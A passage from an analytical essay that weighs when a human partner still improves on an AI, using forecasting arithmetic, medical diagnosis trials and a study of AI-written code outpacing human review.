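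If the person's error is 30 times the AI's and the two errors are independent, the best weight for the person's forecast is about 0.11 per cent, which reduces the error variance by about 0.1 per cent. Any weight above 0.22 per cent makes the combined forecast worse than the AI's alone. If the errors have a correlation of even one thirtieth, the person can add nothing. With independent errors, the share of the variance that the person can remove is 1/(1 + (h/a)²), where h is the person's error and a is the AI's, so it shrinks roughly with the square of the ratio when the gap is large. If Yampolskiy's "factor of five" meant errors five times as large, the reduction would be just under 4 per cent. If his "million times smarter" meant errors a million times as large, it would be about one part in a trillion.

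An ideally weighted human forecast never makes the combined estimate less accurate, because its weight can always be set to zero. The premise that the human adds nothing is usually false, but if the gap between human and AI is large enough, the human adds too little to matter. Any harm has to come from a bad weight or from delay. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, criticise the usual definition of synergy for ignoring both the size of the gain and the time and effort it takes. A 0.1 per cent improvement would satisfy that definition even if it took the person a week.

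The formula gives each person one fixed weight for every question, so it undervalues people who are usually less accurate but occasionally know something decisive. The psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example is a statistical rule that predicts a man will go to the cinema, when an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer may deserve nearly all the weight in that case, even if their overall weight should be close to zero. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show that synergy depends on each side's ability to recognise and correct the other's errors case by case, and that knowing only each side's overall accuracy is generally not enough to achieve it. Rare cases are therefore a better argument for keeping a person than any average score, provided the person can recognise them.

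### Other machines as partners

A second AI can also supply a second opinion, as in chess. Whether it helps more than a person depends not only on its accuracy but also on how closely its errors match the first AI's. Suppose the two AIs are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their forecasts cuts the variance by 5 per cent, half the reduction from adding the independent person whose errors are three times as large. At a correlation of 0.8, the second AI and the person would be equally valuable.

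Those correlations are invented, but people who build forecasting systems face the same comparison. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites recent work showing that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates what the group already has. The reason follows from an identity used in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026). The squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts around that average. If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 90 and 50 per cent and it happens, their squared errors average 0.13. The spread is 0.04, so the average forecast of 70 per cent has a squared error of 0.09.

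Metaculus's bot results show that adding forecasters to a team can help or hurt. In the spring, the best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Larger teams did worse than these small ones. In the summer, the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08. The differences among the small teams could be noise. The decline in the large teams is consistent with poor weighting, since the aggregation gave bad bots as much weight as good ones.

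People can also lose their value as partners by listening to the AI first. Suppose 100 people make estimates with independent errors of 3, while the AI's error is 1. The average of the people's estimates has an error of only 0.3. If each person then averages their own estimate with the AI's, each person's error falls from 3 to about 1.6. But the error of the crowd's average rises from 0.3 to about 0.5, because all 100 estimates now include the AI's mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI advice helped individuals but harmed the crowd. A team that wants independent human judgement should therefore collect it before showing anyone the AI's estimate.

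### The two-threshold model

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who gives an AI's report the wrong weight because they ignore shared evidence. The person and the AI have each seen some of the many small clues about a quantity, and each reports the average of what it has seen. The overlap, L, is the fraction of the AI's clues that the person already had. The person treats the AI's report as independent evidence and so counts the shared clues twice instead of once, a mistake that psychologists call correlation neglect.

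The model measures ability as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Let p be the precision of the background knowledge that both start with, q the precision of the person's clues and s that of the AI's clues, and let T be the sum of all three. The expected squared errors are then:

- Person alone: 1/(p + q)
- AI alone: 1/(p + s)
- Person using the AI's report: 1/T + 2Ls/T²

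The last term is the penalty for overlap. Setting p and q to 1 and the overlap to two thirds gives the following errors for three AI systems of increasing ability.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The weakest AI makes the person slightly worse, because it contributes little new information and a lot of double counting. An AI as good as the person helps. The strongest AI still improves on the person alone, but would do better by itself. Pairing pays only between two values of s. The lower one, the augmentation threshold, is (p + q)(2L − 1), or 0.67 here. The upper one, the automation threshold, is

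[q − 2Lp + √((q − 2Lp)² + 8Lq(p + q))] / 4L

which comes to 1.11. So in this example the pair is the best choice only while the AI's precision lies between two thirds of the person's and about a tenth more than the person's.

That narrow window depends on the overlap. If fewer than half of the AI's clues are familiar to the person, the lower threshold disappears and even a weak AI helps. With the same p and q but an overlap above three quarters, pairing never helps, and the best choice switches from the person alone to the AI alone as soon as the AI is the better of the two.

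All of the pair's losses in the model come from double counting. A person who weighed the evidence correctly would always add something, so replacing them would never improve accuracy. Amin and colleagues nevertheless call automation "ultimately unavoidable" if AI improves and people's use of it does not. This is close to Yampolskiy's conclusion, but importantly, the brain can stay the same as long as the person learns to weigh advice better or software does the weighing.

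Automation is also "unavoidable" only if the AI can reach enough of the clues. Suppose the overlap is still two thirds but half of the person's clues are out of the AI's reach, perhaps because they come from a private conversation. The AI's precision then can't rise above 0.75, so it never reaches the automation threshold of 1.11. Greater intelligence doesn't help in this model, because the AI lacks access to the remaining clues. For some kinds of forecast, the person's position therefore depends on what they can find out that nobody has put online.

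### Yes-or-no decisions

A team can blend two estimates, but on a yes-or-no question it often has to follow one partner or the other. This choice matters only when they disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. The team therefore beats its better member only if, in those cases, it picks the right partner more often than the better member is right.

Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time and a person 80 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 26 cases in 100, and the AI is right in 18 of these and the person in 8. Always following the AI gets 90 cases right, so to do better the team must choose correctly in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or about 69 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on only 14 cases, and the person is right in 2 of them. The team would then have to choose correctly in more than about 86 per cent of disagreements,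 and could gain at most 2 percentage points.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to turn this into general limits. They consider only teams that combine two finished answers using each partner's confidence, not teams that reach new answers by talking. They argue that such a team can beat its better member only if the correlation between the partners' errors is below a threshold, and that above it no rule for combining answers can work. They also give upper and lower bounds on the gain, which depend on how far the partners differ in metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong.

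The mathematics is less secure than the word "impossibility" in the paper's title suggests. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for the threshold holds only when both partners' accuracy is close to chance. They contradict themselves about other cases, putting the threshold at 0.8 for two partners who are each right 80 per cent of the time but saying that near-perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors. Their formula for the best team's accuracy also gives 75 per cent for two partners guessing at random, when no rule could do better than 50.

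The impossibility result also looks too strong. Two equally good partners who report their confidence exactly can be treated as two equally good estimators. Averaging their evidence reduces the error unless they always make identical mistakes, and for a yes-or-no question this means following whoever is more confident. The gain may be tiny when their errors are highly correlated, but it doesn't drop to zero once the correlation passes some threshold.

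Their experimental results are more useful than the theorem. They analysed 4,000 pairings of people and AI models that had sorted the same images into 16 categories. Pairs whose error correlation was below the threshold beat their better member by 4.2 per cent on average. The others gained 0.3 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the pairs below the threshold, gains were larger where the partners differed more in metacognitive sensitivity. People report their confidence crudely, which is probably enough to eliminate a gain that exists only in theory.

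### Does the human share still help?

When a human and an AI forecast equally well, the best mixture weights them equally and reduces the error variance to (1 + r)/2 of what either achieves alone, where r is the correlation between their errors. Even a correlation of 0.6 gives a 20 per cent reduction. Pairs of professionals and bots should therefore be doing unusually well at the moment. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining superforecasters with AI over using either alone. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it for forecasters who are as good as the machines.

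The best evidence for mixing forecasts comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news independently and make forecasts. A supervising agent investigates their disagreements, and a statistical correction then moves the final probability away from 50 per cent, because language models' forecasts are too close to it. On 1,610 questions drawn from 322 busy prediction markets, the AI had a Brier score of 0.1258 and the market 0.1106, where lower is better. A mixture that gave the AI about a third of the weight beat both. Small differences in Brier score can matter, since even a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70 per cent chance averages 0.21 on such questions.

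In that test the AI was the weaker partner, but on 76 market questions from ForecastBench it was the stronger one. The market price scored 0.096 and the AI, without seeing the price, scored 0.085 (lower is better). When the AI was also given the price, its score improved to 0.075. A human crowd that was worse than the AI had reduced the AI's error by about 12 per cent. Mixing the price into the AI's finished forecast did not improve it further, probably because the AI had already taken the price into account. Seventy-six questions is a small sample, and Dominus's much larger count of entrants that failed to beat the price is another reason to be cautious about this result.

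Experiments with panels of people also support this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises two of them. In 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues showed language models the median human forecast, and the models became 17 to 28 per cent more accurate. In 2025 Abels and Lenaerts compared groups of 2 to 16 members and found that mixed groups beat both all-human and all-AI ones. The people were individually less accurate than the models but differed more from one another, as the formula requires.

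A single expert seems to be worth less. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) asked people and language models to predict how new business ventures would do. Combining the best human with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a worse result than using the model alone, and so did every larger group the researchers tried. But they used standard voting rules, which don't weight judges by their reliability. A human with an error of 3 would also worsen an AI's estimate in a plain average but improve it at a weight of 10 per cent, so the result is stronger evidence against combining forecasts without such weights than against including a human. The researchers leave open whether working together during the forecast would help.

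Another experiment did let people work with the AI. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), 78 people worked in teams of three, and 14 of the 26 teams had access to a language model. The teams forecast 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Some participants mostly adopted the model's answer, some used it to check their own guess, and some reasoned back and forth with it. People's own abilities predicted the assisted teams' results better than the model's benchmark scores did. That is encouraging for skilled forecasters, but some people can be better partners than others even if the AI alone would beat all of them.

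On this evidence, adding human forecasts still helps when they come from many people with information of their own, but whether adding one expert helps is unproven. The experiments that mixed human and AI forecasts also mostly used AI systems from before bots matched the professionals in 2026. Metaculus could provide a much better test, since it already has forecasts from both groups on the same questions. If the errors of professionals and bots have a correlation of 0.3, the professionals' forecasts will remain useful until their error is about 3.3 times the bots'.

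An individual forecaster may become too slow to be useful before he becomes too inaccurate. De Neufville writes that an AI can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. A forecast that waits for him arrives a week late, and the delay may do more harm than his judgement does good. A crowd of traders can contribute without being in the loop, because they have already done their work when the AI looks up the market price.

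People also contribute by building the forecasting systems. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, suggests that building and evaluating these bots could become a significant human task. Metaculus's spring results indicate that this work matters. Metaculus entered its own bots, which ran leading models with one standard prompt, and none finished in the top ten. Outside developers, many of whom had access to the same models, built the bots that did. They finished their work before the questions arrived, so it improved the forecasts without delaying them.

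## Medicine and other expert decisions: when the human lowers the score

A forecasting team can average two probabilities, but a doctor usually has to choose one diagnosis and one treatment. In nearly all experiments on such decisions, the AI offers advice and the person makes the final choice, so the pair's score depends on when the person accepts the advice. Medicine has some of the best evidence on this because several trials have compared doctors with and without AI, and a few have also tested the AI alone on the same cases.

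### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that tested the human alone, the AI alone and the pair. On average, the pairs did better than humans alone but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. That shortfall was a Hedges' g of 0.23, or 2.3 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10.

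The larger shortfall of 0.35 in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is based on only 54 experiments. It shrank to 0.20 when the team excluded eight outliers.

The 2024 review also split the results by which partner was stronger. Where humans were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One study in the review produced both outcomes with the same procedure and equally accurate AI systems:

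| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Pair | Human's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, people lose the ability to supervise an AI at about the time it starts to outperform them, which would be a problem for experts who hope to move from doing the work to checking it.

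Results also depend on the type of task. In the 2024 review, pairs fell short of the better partner by 0.27 on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. They came out 0.19 ahead on creation tasks, such as writing a text, though that gain could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, AI alone beat humans on decision tasks and performed about as well as them on creation tasks. Pairs also beat unaided humans by more when the AI was the stronger partner, mainly on decision tasks. Diagnosis is largely a decision task, so one would expect AI to help doctors a lot but gain very little from their help.

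Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, object that the 2024 review mostly pooled experiments with simple classifiers, which may be weak evidence about today's systems. This was a good objection to that review, but the 2026 analysis included only generative AI and found the same pattern.

Reviews limited to medicine reach a similar conclusion with less certainty. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria. In the two that scored diagnosis and management together, doctors with a language model scored 4.88 percentage points higher than doctors without one. But the predicted range for a new study runs from 32 points lower to 41 points higher, which is too wide to be useful. Doctors working with AI did not consistently outperform the AI alone.

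### Two trials with the same written cases

The best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. The cases came from real patients and included the history, physical examination and test results. They had never been published, so the AI could not have seen them in training. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4.

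The doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final choice, and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close that gap by improving how doctors and AI work together. Their instructions made GPT-4 analyse each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy clinicians worked on the same six cases. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others answered first and could then revise.

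| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% |

The new arrangement removed most of the loss. In the 2024 trial, adding the doctors lowered the AI's score by about 16 points. In the later trial it lowered the score by between 2 and 5 points, which was not statistically different from zero. The AI alone did about equally well in both trials, so the improvement probably came from the way the doctors used it. The doctors in the later trial may also have been more used to such tools, since only 8 per cent had never used generative AI before, against 32 per cent in the earlier trial.

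The AI's lead is less certain than the table suggests. Its 92 per cent score comes from three attempts at six cases, and with the margin of error, its lead over the unaided doctors could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The scoring may also favour a language model. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points, and much of the rest went to listing evidence and next steps. A model can write these out in seconds, while the doctors had about ten minutes per case.

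### Overruling a right machine and following a wrong one

A doctor who makes the final decision can lower the pair's score by overruling the AI when it is right or by following it when it is wrong. Following it is the error known as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Suppose that an AI would diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor 75, and that the two then compare answers:

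| Before comparing | Patients | Final diagnosis right | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 70 | Nothing |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 12 | The doctor overrules the AI in 8 cases |
| Only the doctor right | 5 | 3 | The doctor follows the AI in 2 cases |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 | Neither has the right answer |
| Total | 100 | 85 | |

A doctor who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment would get 95 patients right. This pair gets 85 right, because the doctor wrongly overrules the AI on eight patients and wrongly follows it on two. That is ten more than the doctor alone and five fewer than the AI alone.

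The pair does worse than the AI only when the doctor rejects correct advice more often than they catch a mistake. Automation bias cannot explain this, because a doctor who accepted every suggestion would get 90 right, the same as the AI. It does explain why pairs so rarely do better than the AI, and it can make a good doctor less accurate than they would be without help.

As the AI improves, a doctor whose skill stays the same will find it harder to improve on its results. Suppose the AI now gets 98 patients right, and the doctor would have got only one of the other two right. The doctor can then correct at most one mistake, and wrongly overruling the AI once in the 24 cases where only the AI is right cancels out that gain. Doctors who accept 95 per cent of the AI's corrections would still make its results worse, because they would wrongly overrule it in an average of 1.2 of those 24 cases.

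Real doctors accept far fewer corrections from AI. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, a 2026 study of a diagnostic assistant, found that physicians whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it after AI advice in only 35 to 47 per cent of cases. In some of the other cases, the AI was probably wrong too. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites research on "algorithm aversion", the habit of overriding a program's advice even after hearing that the program is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts.

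Doctors also follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for those with unaltered advice. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores by an average of about 23 points on the cases where they were planted.

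All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and using the advice was optional. About 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that faulty advice is worse than none. It also used an error rate of one in two, far above that of a good diagnostic system, so it measures how doctors react to errors but provides little evidence of how often patients would be harmed.

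Automation bias can do little harm when the AI is very accurate. The AI tested in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), working alone, was right 97.7 per cent of the time, and its help more than doubled the odds that a reader made the correct diagnosis. In just 0.6 per cent of assisted readings, a reader who had been right without the AI was wrong with it.

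Doctors can also catch mistakes. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of the AI's responses. They usually spotted these fabrications, and the cardiologist and AI together made fewer errors overall. But the trial did not test the AI alone, and the 6.5 per cent figure leaves out any fabrications the cardiologists failed to notice.

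### Evidence from working clinics

Both errors also occur outside the laboratory. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a language model into its patient records. Most of the staff who use it are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe on their own. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which staff had asked the model for advice.

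The AI's advice matched local guidelines in 99 per cent of consultations, but clinicians changed nothing in 62 per cent of them. Reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the clinicians' original notes and judged that the advice had reduced the risk in only 118 consultations, so most of the risks remained. The AI also made potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and clinicians at least partly adopted 67 of these, more than half. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

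A later version of the system read the notes automatically and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this version with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients in 16 clinics. The trial is much stronger evidence than written cases because its main outcome was what happened to patients over the next 14 days.

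Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, but the true effect could be anywhere from 13 fewer to one more. Officers with the AI wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

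An expert panel then examined 1,000 of the red alerts, which warned of critical problems, and judged 92 per cent of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of their decisions unjustified. Under-use of good advice was clearly the bigger problem. Even if the 716 included every case of neutral or unsafe advice and every case of full compliance, the officers would still have neglected some or all of the sound advice without justification in at least 439 cases.

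Doctors' willingness to accept advice can also change quickly. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolisms (blocked arteries in the lung). The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the flagged embolisms at first, but 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as carefully. We can't tell which from agreement rates alone.

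Some of these radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Still, the hospital system got more work done without removing its radiologists. After the AI arrived, each one read almost twice as many scans a month, and patient mortality did not change.

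### Helping doctors know when to distrust the AI

Doctors who accept wrong advice and reject right advice might do better if they were told which is which. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

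The result is encouraging, particularly because the score covered the three sound recommendations as well as the three faulty ones, so the warnings did not simply make doctors suspicious of everything. But the ratings came from three other language models. If those models can recognise a bad recommendation, software could use their ratings to withhold it or ask for a new one before any doctor sees it. The trial did not test this, so it is unclear whether the doctors added anything to what the four models could have achieved without them.

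The order in which doctor and AI give their opinions also affects how independent those opinions are. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of answers from their two groups. When the AI went first, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3 per cent of cases. This rose to 48 per cent when the AI had already received the doctor's answers, even though it had been instructed to ignore them. An AI that repeats the doctor's ideas can't correct them, and its agreement gives the doctor false reassurance. Software can easily prevent this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has produced its own.

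### Objections to the comparison with AI alone

**Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work.** Clinicians had already talked to each patient, examined them, ordered tests and decided which findings belonged in the summary. Adding a doctor may have made the final answers worse, but the "AI alone" in these trials still depended on that earlier work. Goh and colleagues explicitly warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

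This objection holds better for some medical tasks than others. According to Medical Economics, physicians who judged 159 simulated consultations preferred Google's system AMIE to human doctors for several parts of the interview. They rated its history-taking favourably in 85 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for the doctors. Simulated patients are easier to interview than frightened or confused ones, but talking to patients no longer looks like a task AI cannot do. AI would still need a body to feel an abdomen or perform surgery.

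**Researchers wrote the AI's instructions.** Goh and colleagues refined their prompt over several attempts, while the doctors in their trial had no training and had to improvise. Part of the 16-point gap may therefore reflect the researchers' skill at using GPT-4. That makes the AI's score a joint achievement too, but it gives little reason to think a doctor is needed at the bedside, because a hospital can write good instructions once and use them for every patient, as the Kenyan clinics did. As with forecasting bots, people then contribute before the case arrives.

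**Nobody knows in advance which partner is better.** The test for synergy compares the pair with whichever partner did better, but a hospital has to choose before it sees the results. If one method had to be used for both the hotel reviews and the birds, the pair would have been the best choice, averaging 79.5 per cent against 73 for the AI alone and 68 for humans alone. Even choosing the better partner for each task would have averaged only 77. Pairing can therefore be a sensible precaution where the AI's strengths are unknown.

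The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair. Suppose the human, the AI and the pair are all equally good, and each is tested with 25 participants, so that chance makes each measured average wrong by about 0.2 standard deviations. The higher of the human's and the AI's averages will tend to be too high by chance, so the pair will seem to fall short by about 0.11 when there is no real loss. This may explain part of the 0.35 shortfall in the 2026 analysis. It explains little where the AI is far ahead, because then it is clear which partner is better. A hospital that performs a task thousands of times can also find out which is better by testing both.

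### Does better design produce synergy?

So far, better design has mainly brought doctors up to the AI's level. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors working with GPT-4 came within a few points of its score, and nothing in the results suggests that they did better than GPT-4 alone. The trial could have missed a small benefit from pairing doctors with AI, because it had only enough participants to detect differences of about 10 points between the two ways of working. Everett and colleagues still hope that doctors and AI can do better together than either does alone, and they cite earlier work on image analysis in which humans remained better at ambiguous cases.

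The gains from AI also seem to be largest for people who know least. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a study of 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of cases and those without it in 32.4 per cent. In one case, 85 per cent of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. The students with the model probably contributed little to that diagnosis, since none of their classmates reached it unaided.

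Dividing the work looks more promising than having both partners answer the same question. Everett and colleagues describe a system for detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Its developers trained it to be most accurate where pathologists are weakest, and to learn when to request a human opinion. The 2026 meta-analysis also found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance.

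A system that refers only difficult cases to a person could use human judgement without slowing down routine ones, but it would also take people out of most decisions. Its success would depend on whether the AI can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, because a pathologist can't correct an error on a slide they never see.

### Who would take the doctor out?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that AI alone is likely to provide the best care in tasks that consist of thinking. They rejected the view that AI-aided doctors will be the top tier of medicine and that AI without doctors will be its "economy class". Medical Economics reports that they expect AI to be ready to work alone in some, and perhaps many, areas by 2030. Two of the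 four have a financial interest: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

Their case rests partly on the 2024 meta-analysis and partly on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. The evidence supports their claim much better for well-defined diagnostic questions than for a patient's care from start to finish. The physician Sumant Ranji urges caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, citing medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. The Kenyan trial supports his caution, since better notes and treatment plans did not detectably reduce treatment failures.

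In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. His point is reasonable for emergencies, where someone may have to act physically within minutes, but less convincing for adjusting a dose of medicine.

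In a 2023 trial that Medical Economics describes, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days. Patients whose physicians adjusted it took more than 56 days, probably because a program can check on a patient every day, while a doctor has other patients to see. Here the human mainly added delay, which the patient had a reason to avoid.

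Employers also have a financial reason to remove the human. In the Kenyan trial, the AI's advice cost about four US cents per patient, and the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without it. A clinic that could do without those 11 minutes of staff time would save far more than the AI costs. But the officers typed in all the information the AI had about each patient, so a clinic would need another way to examine patients and record the findings before it could dismiss the officers.

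## Software agents: waiting for a person

A consultation in the Kenyan clinics took 11 minutes however quickly the AI replied. Programming has the same problem on a larger scale, because AI agents write code much faster than anyone can read it. Even a person who makes no mistakes can be a bottleneck, because the agents have to wait for them.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. The rest takes as long as before and soon accounts for most of the total, as the ten-minute approval did in the earlier example of an AI that became a hundred times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 10 of them human work such as choosing the design and reviewing the code, and the AI then gets faster at everything else.

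| Speed of the AI | Hours if the person keeps their part | Hours if the AI does that too |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 100 | 100 |
| 10 times faster | 19 | 10 |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 times faster | 10.1 | 0.1 |

If a person does a fraction h of the original hours and the AI becomes s times faster at the rest, the project becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. When h is one tenth, this speedup can never exceed 10. Handing the person's part to the AI as well makes the project a further 1 − h + hs times faster, which grows without limit as s increases. With h still at one tenth, this further gain is 1.9 times when the AI is 10 times faster and about 101 times when it is 1,000 times faster.

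The number of hours saved by handing over the human part hardly changes, though, from 9 in the second row of the table to just under 10 in the last. Someone with a single project therefore has about the same reason to drop the reviewer in both cases. The incentive grows with the AI's speed only for those who can use the extra speed, such as a firm with hundreds of projects waiting or a competitor to beat.

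Hours of work also understate the delay, because reviewers have other things to do and go home at night. If the 10 hours of human work are split into ten pieces, and each waits four hours for a reviewer, the fastest project takes about 50 hours instead of 10.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main version of a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers across 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

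The company roughly reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

More developers were each submitting more, so the company's total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

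People reviewed more pull requests in total than before. But the share they reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent while the volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

There was no obvious drop in code quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the missing reviews may have contributed little. But automated review expanded over the same period and may have replaced them, and the measures would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain in three years. He and colleagues claim only to have ruled out a sudden drop in quality. The company could learn more by choosing changes at random for human review and comparing their faults a year later with those of changes that no person reviewed.

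The human reviews that remained also took longer. After allowing for size, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Towards the end of the study the company began to approve some changes automatically, so it solved its reviewing problem mainly by requiring less human review.

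At least one software company, StrongDM, forbids people to review its agents' code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company's instructions to its agents, which state that code "must not be reviewed by humans". In online discussions, some developers criticised the quality of code produced this way, and others wanted people to keep reviewing selected matters. The same study surveyed developers and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up. This may be because the most overloaded developers are the most likely to try AI review, but the finding gives little support to the hope that better tools will let human reviewers keep up.

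### Review, testing or customers

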